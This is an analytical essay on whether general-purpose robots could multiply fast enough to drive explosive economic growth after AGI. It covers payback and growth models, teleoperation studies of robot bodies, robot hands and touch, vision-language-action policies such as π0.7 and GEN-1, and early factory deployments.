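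The need for human supervision would limit growth even if robots were free. Ten of the half-speed robots do as much work in a year as a person would do in 21,900 hours, and watching them takes 8,760 hours, so each hour of supervision yields 2.5 hours' worth of human work. If every manual worker became a robot supervisor, manual output could rise only 2.5-fold before supervisors ran out. Growth could continue only if the number of robots one person can supervise kept rising. So *rL* could exceed 1 for the first million robots and fall below 1 later, as it does in Zaccone and colleagues' model when *f* is negative.

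Even if robots need no supervisors, a payback time based on wages is only a rough guide to how fast they could multiply. If a $30,000 robot's earnings could be turned directly into more robots, *r* would be almost 9 and the stock would double in about a month. But when Binder puts a robot at that price into the input-output model, output takes about ten and a half months to double, because factories and power stations take longer to multiply than robots do.

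The wage would also change. A worker earns $30 an hour partly because workers are scarce, and cheap robots would end that scarcity. Binder's third part estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the current wage. If competition cut the price of the work to that level, the $30,000 robot would take about 17 months to earn back its price. The robot would presumably get cheaper too, since nobody would have to be paid to make it, so 17 months isn't a forecast either. The prices of the work and the robot both depend on the growth rate that the calculation is supposed to help predict.

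Finally, a robot can be profitable without helping to make more robots. One that folds hotel laundry might earn back its purchase price in a year, but it adds nothing to *r* unless the owner spends the profit on more machines and somebody has the capacity to build them. Short payback times are therefore good evidence that firms will want to buy robots, but much weaker evidence that the stock of robots could grow through its own work.

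### What costlier robots do to growth

When Binder raises robot and computing costs tenfold, the growth rate under emergency staffing falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to 18. Binder later writes that this increase in costs would not affect the growth rate significantly. That seems too strong, since the rate falls by two-fifths, but the larger point stands because an economy that doubles every 18 months would still be growing far faster than any economy does now.

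The test changes only costs, but poor performance can be expressed as a higher cost per hour of work. At half speed and half the hours, Binder's $30,000 robot would replace one full-time worker instead of four, so the same work would take four times as many robots. If each robot also cost $100,000, the cost per hour of work would be about 13 times Binder's central figure. The $100,000 robot in the payback table therefore falls outside the tenfold test, even without a supervisor.

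In a comment on the forum version, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, Binder says the model assumes AI workers need about as much computing as a human brain. If they needed 1,000 times as much, the need for computing could be "a strong drag on economic growth", though Binder expects falling costs would soon remove it.

The model's assumptions about working life are also generous for an immature robot. In Binder's data, equipment in general loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, which corresponds to an average life of five to ten years. A robot that aged like other equipment would easily pass the reproduction test at *r* = 1. With growth of 0.79 a year and depreciation of 15%, the economy must build new robots equal to 94% of its existing stock each year. If robots lasted only a year, that figure would be 179%, and robot manufacturing would take up nearly 3% of output instead of 1.4%, which the economy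 could easily sustain.

This differs from the case in which a one-year life stopped growth altogether because *r* was fixed at 1 there, whereas Binder's economy can raise *r* by moving factories from other products to robots. That is easy as long as robots are cheap for the work they do. With the $100,000 half-speed robot, the same rough arithmetic puts robot manufacturing at nearly a fifth of output if the robots have a normal life, and at more than a third if they last one year. (Growth would slow in response, which would reduce both shares somewhat.) Robots that were both short-lived and expensive would use up much of the output intended for growth, though an economy could cope with either problem alone.

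### Why such a small industry matters so much

If robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, it may seem odd that the forecasts depend on them so heavily. A simplified production rule shows why. Suppose that output *Y* requires fixed amounts of capital *K* and labour *N*, where labour can come from people or robots:

*Y* = min(*K*/*k*, *N*/*n*)

Here *k* and *n* are the amounts of capital and labour needed for each unit of output. If robots can't do the work, *N* grows only as fast as the human workforce. Doubling the number of factories then adds nothing to output, because half of them have no one to run them. If robots can do the work, labour becomes something the economy can build, so *N* can grow along with *K*. Binder gives the shortage of workers as the main reason that today's economy reinvests so little of its output in new capacity.

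The 1.4% covers only making the robots once they work. It is small because each robot supplies a great deal of labour for its price, which is also why the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that making robots holds back growth much less than expanding energy and raw materials does. Not having a working robot would slow growth far more. Output in Binder's model still doubles in about 18 months if robots are ten times too expensive, but it doubles only every few decades, as it does now, if no robot can do the work.

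## Are today's robot bodies good enough for a skilled operator?

Whether working robots would follow soon after AGI depends largely on whether today's robots lack only good control or good bodies as well.

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether today's robot bodies are good enough in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra asks whether humanoids aren't very useful yet because of "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She tentatively leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. If robots don't have good hands, she would like to know why, and whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one.

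Lee thinks today's robot bodies fall short in two ways. Robot hands lack the touch sensors and precise movement of human hands, so robots struggle to grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. Robots are also inefficient, unreliable and expensive to repair. He describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A short trial with a person at the controls can provide good evidence about the first complaint but almost none about the second.

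### The case that the hardware is ready

Binder agrees with Cotra but is more confident, writing that hardware "is not the bottleneck for robotic automation". Industrial arms have had more precision and force than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or reason about what they were doing. When a person controlled the machine directly, it could do skilled work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.

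Binder also thinks hands matter less than they seem to. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and current robot hands are better than that. An engineer can also mount a drill on the robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need to grip it and squeeze the trigger.

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot policies, makes a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He says that more than a decade ago, robots could clean an entire house "if teleoperated". Better hands would let robots do more, but policies can't yet match a human operator even on robots with simple grippers. Hausman has a stake in this argument because his company is built on it, but he has also seen many robots work under human control.

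These examples show that machines with competent operators can do skilled work, but not how fast the machines work, which matters a great deal for growth. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be present, and people will put up with very slow work on the seabed or behind a radiation shield. The hook is good evidence that elaborate fingers aren't always necessary, but its user still has a human shoulder and elbow, feels the pull of the cable, and often has a natural hand on the other side.

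### Testing a body with a human operator

Teleoperation can test a robot's body separately from its usual control, because a trained person can control it competently even if no AI could. If the operator works as quickly and reliably as with bare hands, the body is good enough for that task. A slow or failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the body or in the link between the operator and the robot. Performance under teleoperation is therefore a minimum for what the body can do.

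Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly direct version of this test in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, using ten household tasks and a pair of robot arms. The arms had two-finger grippers for the first four tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. People attempted each task 40 times with their bare hands and 40 times with each teleoperation system. One system used virtual reality, while the others used leader arms, which are small copies of the robot's arms that the operator moves directly. The team's own leader-arm system also pushes back on the operator when a learned model predicts that the attempt is about to fail.

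The table gives average times in seconds for successful attempts.

| Task | Bare hands | Virtual reality | Leader arms with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 | 234 | 157 |
| Take a pen from a holder and uncap it | 7 | 52 | 31 |
| Pour water | 12 | 104 | 78 |
| Open a box and use the tape measure inside | 23 | 252 | 144 |
| Pass a cup between arms | 8 | 98 | 60 |
| Take the lids off three bowls | 14 | 186 | 78 |
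| Pick up a spoon | 19 | 328 | 174 |
| Scoop salt | 9 | 67 | 37 |
| Scoop rice | 11 | 74 | 41 |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 | 70 | 44 |

With assistance, operators succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, almost as many as the 397 with bare hands, but they took about six times as long to do the ten tasks. With virtual reality, they succeeded in only 309 attempts and took almost 11 times as long as with bare hands. Even on the soybean task, where the slowdown was smallest, they were 3.7 times slower than with bare hands.

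So these bodies could do the tasks reliably but not quickly. The tasks were also fairly easy for a robot, since none involved a heavy load or a tight-fitting part. And the best system includes a learned model, so its results don't come from human control alone.

Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, removed the robot hand from the comparison. Sixteen participants, from novices to eye surgeons, guided an instrument to five targets inside a model eye, both by hand and through a robot that held the same instrument. Everyone reached every target without injuring the eye, but teleoperated trials took three times as long as manual trials and involved 3.5 times as many separate movements.

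This threefold difference can't be due to clumsy robot fingers, because the task didn't use any. Some of it came from inexperience, since the participants were still getting faster when the trials ended. Some came from the robot's capped speed and narrow range of motion, and the measures that depended on those limits improved least with practice. Engineers chose these limits for work inside an eye, where speed matters much less than safety.

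### How much of the delay comes from the body?

If a new interface makes the same robot faster, the old interface caused at least that much of the delay. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, switching from virtual reality to leader arms with assistance cut the total time by 42%. *DexEXO* (2026) compared camera-based teleoperation with two hand exoskeletons that people wear to record demonstrations. Teleoperation did worse overall, and it failed at one task because it lacked precision, responsiveness and force feedback.

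The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a more radical interface called DEXOP. It mechanically links a person's fingers to an unpowered robot hand, so the person moves the robot fingers directly and feels the forces on them. Depending on the task, this was 2.4 to 8 times faster than teleoperation. These figures suggest that much of the usual delay comes from the link between operator and robot, and that the shape and joints of a robot hand are less of a handicap than teleoperation suggests. We can't divide the sixfold delay in the household tasks by these figures, because the tasks and robots were different. Because the hand was unpowered, the result is also no evidence about motor strength or response.

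Changing the body can also make a large difference. *DexWrist* (2025) gave existing arms a new wrist, which cut the operator time per successful demonstration of a drawer task from 57.2 to 29.6 seconds. Across one set of tasks, the reduction ranged from 39% to 69%. On a Franka, an arm that already handled contact well, the new wrist shortened demonstrations by a factor of only 1.2. Some of today's bodies clearly limit their operators, but the remedy in this case was a better wrist that engineers already knew how to make.

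Most operators also feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) tested a cheap remedy that vibrates each of the operator's fingers slightly when the matching robot finger makes contact. With nine participants, success rates rose on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. Participants moved an egg and put a peg in a hole about 12% faster, but took 40% longer to pass an object from one hand to the other. Vibration is a crude substitute for touch, so good feedback would probably help more.

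Gentler contact doesn't always mean better work. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) tested a system that helps operators control force. Novices using it pressed less hard with the thumb when inserting a peg, but they got the peg in only 52% of the time, compared with 64% under a simpler method of force control. Each method was tried only 25 times, so the gap is three pegs. Still, both rates are low, and assembly work often involves fitting pegs into holes.

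An AI could do better than these operators with the same body. It could run on or near the robot, avoiding most of the communication delay, and it could read every joint and force sensor directly. It also wouldn't have to translate a human hand's motions into motions for a robot hand with different proportions. One translation method in the survey lags behind the operator by up to about a tenth of a second.

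Teleoperation trials also overstate how good robot bodies are because the trials are short. Zhou and colleagues paused for two minutes between sets of attempts, partly to keep the equipment from overheating. A factory robot would not get these breaks. Trials this short also can't measure durability, which the survey calls the first bottleneck to putting robot hands to work.

### Brooks's argument about touch

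Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the problem involves both the body and the control. Robot hands can't feel enough, so nobody has the data to train a policy to use touch.

Brooks points out that engineers prepare the data first even in machine learning's successes that seem to learn everything from raw data, such as speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Image systems preserve the arrangement of neighbouring pixels and process them in layers modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which is a technology for recording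 speech. In all three cases, people had already worked out how to capture a signal and store it so that another person could understand it later, but nobody has done this for touch.

The signal is also complicated. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some nerve endings in the fingers detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons separately sense stretch and force. When Brooks was writing, Tesla and the humanoid company Figure were planning to train their robots largely on video of people at work, which contains none of these signals.

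Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and needs four times as long. She does still light the match, which shows that a very good controller can compensate for numb fingertips. But she could feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles, so she had far more information than most robots do. The experiment is better evidence that a robot without touch would be slow than that it couldn't do the work at all.

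Brooks also claims that nobody has built jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design that dates from the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of this hand. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

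### What grippers without touch have done

Part of this argument was tested within months. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of everyday tasks meant to be too hard for current robots. One task was to pick the right key from a keyring in the palm and turn it in a lock without putting the keys down, which Holson thought required "very challenging in-hand manipulation". When he set the challenge, Holson believed that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

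By December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) had shown robots with simple grippers doing many of the tasks, including using a key, spreading peanut butter with a knife, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new training data each. Holson had expected spreading and wiping to need force feedback, and keys and socks to need hands with many fingers. Because the robots had used only cameras and simple grippers, he wrote in a post, "I was wrong on all those counts" (quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*).

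The policies succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, but for judging the body, it matters more that the grippers could do these tasks at all. They couldn't do two of the hardest tasks as set, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. A narrower gripper and a cheap tool would overcome these limits, without the need for an artificial human hand.

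Epoch AI cites the company's work as an example of software making up for limited hardware, and expects that the first big markets, such as warehousing and light manufacturing, won't need full dexterity. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, relays another reply to Brooks, that robots might combine pressure sensors with infrared or other sensors that people don't have. Self-driving cars similarly add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

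Research on robot hands gives this idea some support. According to the survey, one team cut the touch sensors on a hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Another hand, which pulls its fingers with springy tendons, estimates when it touches an object and how stiff the object is without cameras or touch sensors. A third detects a grasp from its operating current alone. None of these hands comes close to human touch, but they suggest that a robot can get by with far fewer than 17,000 receptors.

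Touch sensing still helps robots that have it. In a project called RealDexUMI, fingertip sensors raised policies' success rate on eight tasks from 70% to 88.75%. The touch data that Brooks found missing has also started to appear. TouchScale, a dataset released in October 2026, contains 500 hours of work recorded with touch-sensing gloves. Adding it to a policy's training raised success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%.

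That is a small amount next to the 20,854 hours of video in one training set for robot hands, and it doesn't transfer well. TouchScale tested its model on a type of sensor the model hadn't seen, and the predictions of where contact occurred overlapped with the truth by only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brooks seems to be right that touch lacks a standard recording format like those for sound and images, but he was too pessimistic about what robots could learn without one.

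### Robot hands and the human hand

The best robot hands have about as many joints as they need, but they are much weaker than human hands and feel much less. Most of the robot figures below come from manufacturers, as reported in the survey. "High-end" means the most complex hands of 2025 and 2026, and "simple" means the cheaper hands with rigid linkages that many early humanoids used.

| | Human | High-end robot | Simple robot |
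|---|---|---|---|
| Separately controlled joint motions | roughly 20 | 20 to 22 | 6 |
| Force | several hundred newtons in a full grip | 15 to 20 newtons at a fingertip, 70 in one maker's full grip | about 30 newtons per finger |
| Touch | about 17,000 receptors | up to 1,500 sensing points | none, or fingertips only |

More joints in a robot hand seem to help, up to a point. The electronics company Xiaomi analyzed 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15% to 38% more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi sells a 21-joint hand, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A review of 125 papers concluded that copying human anatomy doesn't improve a hand's ability to move an object within its grasp, although more complex mechanisms can do a wider range of tasks.

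A hand can also have many joints and still be weak. Researchers often test hands on a standard list of 33 human grasps, and several cheap hands now complete all of them. One of these averages a peak fingertip force of just 2.14 newtons, about the weight of a large apple, so it can form the shape of a power grip but can't grip hard. It is difficult to make a hand both dexterous and strong, because a hand with a motor at every joint has to fit 16 to 20 motors into the fingers and palm, where they are small and run hot. Moving the motors to the forearm leaves room for larger ones, but the tendons that connect them to the fingers stretch, rub and need regular adjustment.

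Robot fingertips are more sensitive than their number of sensing points implies. Figure reports that its fingertips can register a force of three grams, and the Canadian company Sanctuary AI reports a sensitivity equivalent to about half a gram. Those are good figures for pressure at one point, but they don't cover slip, texture or stretching of the skin, which human fingers sense at the same time as pressure.

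Finger speed doesn't appear to be a basic obstacle. The German research hand Awiwi, which stores energy in springs, has reached joint speeds of about 3,500 degrees a second, fast enough to bend a joint 90 degrees in under 0.03 seconds. Slow motors are probably not the reason a teleoperated robot takes almost three minutes to pick up a spoon.

### When a poor hand is good enough

Factories don't have to keep using tools and controls made for human hands. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with "crappy hands" could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Binder goes further and proposes mounting tools directly on the arm. *SwapBot* (2026) tested a version of this with 12 people, who operated an arm with interchangeable tools that displayed contact forces on a screen. They worked faster and succeeded more often than with a general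 teleoperation tool. But somebody has to design and make each new tool, so a robot that relies on them is a little closer to an industrial arm.

Even a slow body could be worth copying. Suppose an AI can run a $100,000 robot only as fast as the best teleoperators did the household tasks, at one-sixth of human speed. If a person's work is worth $30 an hour, the robot's is worth $5, and it pays for itself after 20,000 hours. That is about 27 months of continuous work, before the cost of electricity, repairs or supervision. A $30,000 robot would take 6,000 hours, or a little over eight months. Slower hands have to last longer to pay for themselves, so Lee's complaint about durability could matter more than his complaint about dexterity.

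## How much physical work can robots do on their own?

Without a person at the controls, robots can repeat some simple tasks for hours and succeed about 99% of the time, as long as they have trained on those exact tasks. They can also do many familiar tasks in rooms that are new to them. On tasks nobody prepared them for, they succeed perhaps 60% to 80% of the time if the task is short, and they need a person to talk them through longer ones. Demonstration videos often make these three abilities look like one, but the differences matter for growth. Robots that each do one trained task can handle much of a factory's work, but repairing the factory often involves tasks they weren't prepared for.

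### How developers train a robot policy

Most new policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from Physical Intelligence in detail. Training such a policy takes roughly four steps:

1. The developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet. π0.7 starts from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Such a model can tell a spoon from a fork, but it has never moved either.
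2. They attach a smaller network that outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk.
3. They train the policy on recordings of people teleoperating robots, along with other data such as videos of people at work.
4. The robot practises. People correct it or grade its attempts, and the developers may use reinforcement learning, which makes the actions that led to success more likely.

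The third step looks for the policy *π* that maximizes

E[log *π*(*a* | *o*, *C*)]

where *a* is the next stretch of recorded movement, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, *C* is the instruction, and E is the average over all the recordings. In other words, training adjusts the policy until the movements that the operators actually made become as probable as possible.

A robot can often move in more than one good way. If half the operators reached around a cup from the left and half from the right, a policy that averaged their movements would steer the robot into the cup. The smaller network therefore starts with random numbers and refines them over five rounds into one definite movement.

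A robot trained by plain imitation also copies bad work. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight versions of the policy on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry recordings, each with and without labels. With labels, the policy kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without labels it could get worse. This is useful because good demonstrations are scarce, while a robot's own clumsy attempts are easy to record.

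On most of the robots it controls, π0.7 outputs movements in one-second chunks of 50 steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then switches to a newer chunk, so it revises its movements two or three times a second. That is fast enough for folding laundry, but a dropped cup falls about 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, the shortest time between revisions.

Practice can greatly improve a robot's performance. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method for improving its policies through reinforcement learning and used it to train separate specialists for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues then trained a single policy, π0.7, on recordings of the specialists at work. It matched all of them, and it built more boxes and folded more mixed laundry per hour. When the researchers left recordings of earlier policies out of the training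 data, π0.7 did worse on every task in the comparison.

### One trained task for hours

The most reliable results come from GEN-1, a policy that the robotics company Generalist released in April 2026. Generalist first trained it on half a million hours of recordings from people who wore low-cost devices while doing a wide range of activities. This stage used no robot data. The company then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

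Generalist's GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. The company's previous policy averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version without the first stage of training averaged 19%. In longer runs without human help, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks. Its block packing must be well over 99% reliable, because if it had needed help with one block in a hundred, the chance of packing 1,800 without any help would have been less than one in ten million.

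GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier policies, and it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. That matters because teleoperators in Zhou and colleagues' household tests took about six times as long as people using their bare hands. Generalist compares GEN-1's speed only with other policies, so we can't tell how close it comes to human speed.

Even with a 99% success rate, a robot that folds a box every 12 seconds fails about once every 20 minutes. If each failure takes a person one minute to fix, one person could look after about 20 robots. At 95%, each robot would fail every four minutes, and one person could look after only four. At that ratio, a $100,000 robot working at half speed for half the hours never pays for itself. A few percentage points of reliability can therefore determine whether a robot is worth copying.

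Robots can now recover from some failures without a person's help. If GEN-1 bumps a washer out of its grip, it may set the washer down and pick it up again, wedge it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use the other hand. Generalist notes that this improvising can also be a liability, because a user may not want it. GEN-1 did not reach a 99% success rate on every task the company tried, and some jobs need a higher success rate or more speed.

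Preparing a robot for a new task still takes several rounds of work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same cycle at one customer after another: collect demonstrations, train the policy, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The customers' machines range from kitchen robots to a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with no operator on board.

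One of these customers, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants it to eventually build itself. After four days of this cycle, an Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. This is a rare case of a general-purpose robot contributing to its own production, but the task is a tiny part of making a robot, so each Axol still contributes very close to zero new robots.

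### New rooms and new robots

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up or wiping a spill, and it followed far more of them than the company's two previous policies did. The score counts each instruction separately, so it overstates how often the robot would finish a whole job. For example, a robot with a 90% chance of following each instruction would complete five in a row only 59% of the time, unless it could repair its own mistakes.

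Earlier policies also tended to repeat their usual actions in a familiar scene, regardless of the instruction. In one test, the team told the robot to put trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash, the reverse of what every recording showed. π0.7 followed instructions much better than its predecessors.

The same policy can also do a task with a robot body it has never used for that task. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms and never on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to teleoperate. π0.7 still folded shirts with them 80% of the time. It approached the cloth from straight above, whereas people operating the small arms had usually tilted the gripper.

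Ten of the company's best teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience across all its robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time on the same task. They had never folded shirts with these arms and got no practice beforehand. The policy can therefore match a skilled operator on an unfamiliar robot, but people usually improve quickly, so it might not match one who had spent a week with the UR5e.

This kind of transfer would make copying much easier. Developers could train a policy on demonstrations recorded with cheap, light arms, then run it on industrial arms, which factories already know how to buy and maintain.

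### Untrained tasks on request

π0.7 did several short tasks that nobody had recorded for it, including pressing the plunger on a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60% to 80% for new tasks and for new combinations of task and robot. For trained tasks, the rate is often above 90%.

The robot needs more help with longer tasks. Simply asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer doesn't work, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. It does much better when a person talks it through each step with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used these coaching sessions to train a second model that gives the instructions automatically. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as it had with the human coach, and nobody had to record new movements.

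It is hard to say how new such tasks are. Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes* reports that the training data included two recordings with an air fryer. In one, a different robot pushed it closed, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they often can't tell whether the policy was trained on something similar. They argue that this matters little if people can simply ask for what they want, which seems right for most practical purposes. But the uncertainty means that the 60% to 80% range might not hold for tasks less like those in a kitchen or laundry room.

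Scores on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces are much lower, though for an older policy. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, scores 20.5%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. A version that the company Multiverse Computing shrank by 60% scores 30.8%. These scores are a poor guide to what the newest policies can do. The smaller version runs on a computer with just 8 gigabytes of memory, so controlling a robot with a policy of this size may not require much computing power.

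### Humanoids with jointed hands

All the arms in the π0.7 tests had simple two-fingered grippers. Google DeepMind has taken on the harder job of controlling a whole humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's system in July. One model plans the task and tracks its progress, while a vision-language-action model carries out each step. The system can walk an Apollo 2 humanoid to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. It can also work through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

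The success rates vary widely. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* both report the figures below, which come from Google DeepMind's own charts.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, whole body | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
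| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

eesel AI concludes that the extra joints in the hands made the results worse. The hands and grippers did different tasks, so these figures can't settle that. The two light-bulb tasks make a better comparison because the robot and the hand were the same. Unscrewing a bulb is forgiving, but screwing one in requires the hand to keep it aligned while turning it. On an assembly line, a robot that manages this a third of the time would need constant rescue.

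Parada writes that the robots still need to move faster. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" for it on the product page but gives no success rates there. Going from a 40% success rate on a ziplock bag to human level in under four months would be remarkable.

### Could an AI that does all remote work also run a robot?

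Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require the same skills: spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning.

An AI that could do every remote job could operate a robot almost by definition, because teleoperating a robot is a remote job. But an AI could do nearly all office work, and many people would already call it AGI, before it could operate a robot. The skills office work requires are also less demanding than their names suggest. For example, an animator can spend an hour on one second of movement and correct it afterwards, while a robot has to move in real time and can't undo a spill.

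The evidence supports Binder on planning and perception. On 34 benchmarks that test whether a model can locate the right object in an image, GroundingPI, a model specialized for robots, averages 73.7%, compared with 71.5% for a general-purpose GPT-6 model (Le Fil Robotique, *GroundingPI*, 2026). Binder also points out that language models already direct robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. In the air-fryer experiment, the human coach mainly contributed the order of the steps, which a general language model could easily supply.

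The argument is weaker for controlling the movements themselves. In both the Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind systems, a model trained on physical data still has to carry out each step. Speed is one reason to keep this model small. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and takes 0.04 to 0.13 seconds to produce a chunk of actions on one data-centre chip. A companion model with 14 billion parameters, which generates images of what the scene should look like next, takes 1.25 seconds on four such chips. A far larger language model would probably respond too slowly to catch a slipping part.

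An AGI could train a small, fast policy to control the fingers instead of controlling them directly, though, much as human developers do now. Whether Binder is right then depends mostly on whether the AGI could get the data to train that policy.

### How serious is the data shortage?

Brooks doubts robots' dexterity largely because data about touch and force is missing. GEN-1's results suggest that the gap is real but that developers can fill it without using many robots. After training on the same hour of robot data, the model succeeds 99% of the time if it has been through the first stage of training, but only 19% if it hasn't. The first-stage data wasn't available to download, so Generalist had to equip people to record half a million hours of it, which is about 85 years of one person's waking life.

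Ordinary video may also be more useful than Brooks expected. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that as its models get larger, they begin to transfer skills from videos of people to robots. The video-generation company Runway has since trained a robot model called Praxis-1 mostly on footage filmed from an onlooker's viewpoint instead of on teleoperated demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

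The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of its robot data than when they removed a fifth at random. This limits how much a large fleet of working robots would help. Ten thousand robots recording their work around the clock would gather half a million hours of data in about two days, but if they were all folding boxes, the recordings would contain almost nothing about how to wire a motor.

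An industrial explosion might not need robots that can do tasks they weren't trained on, at least for routine production. If each task required one hour of robot data, as GEN-1's did, 100 people could record data for 10,000 factory tasks in two or three working weeks. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because the hour doesn't include testing and retraining, and many factory tasks are harder than folding a box. Physical Intelligence, which would benefit from making the job sound easy, writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require an entire company. It also wrote in February 2026 that many components of a robot application are open research problems with "no widely known effective recipe". An AGI could do much of that research and engineering, but it would still have to test the results on real robots, or in a simulator accurate enough to replace them.

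## How do general-purpose robots perform and last in paid work?

A few humanoids have done simple jobs in factories and warehouses for months at a time, mostly picking things up in one place and putting them down in another. The companies involved publish running hours and totals, but they say little about how often the robots fail and even less about how long they last.

### Loading car parts at BMW

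The fullest account of a humanoid at work is Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. It describes the 11 months that the company's second humanoid model, Figure 02, spent at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots worked there. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed them on a fixture for industrial arms to weld.

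Figure set three targets. A full cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly, to within 5 mm, in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift. Nobody should have to pause or reset it during the shift. A ten-hour shift at that pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot that just met the accuracy target could still misload about four of them.

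The company reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded, but not the accuracy achieved or how often people had to intervene. BMW hasn't disputed the totals, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

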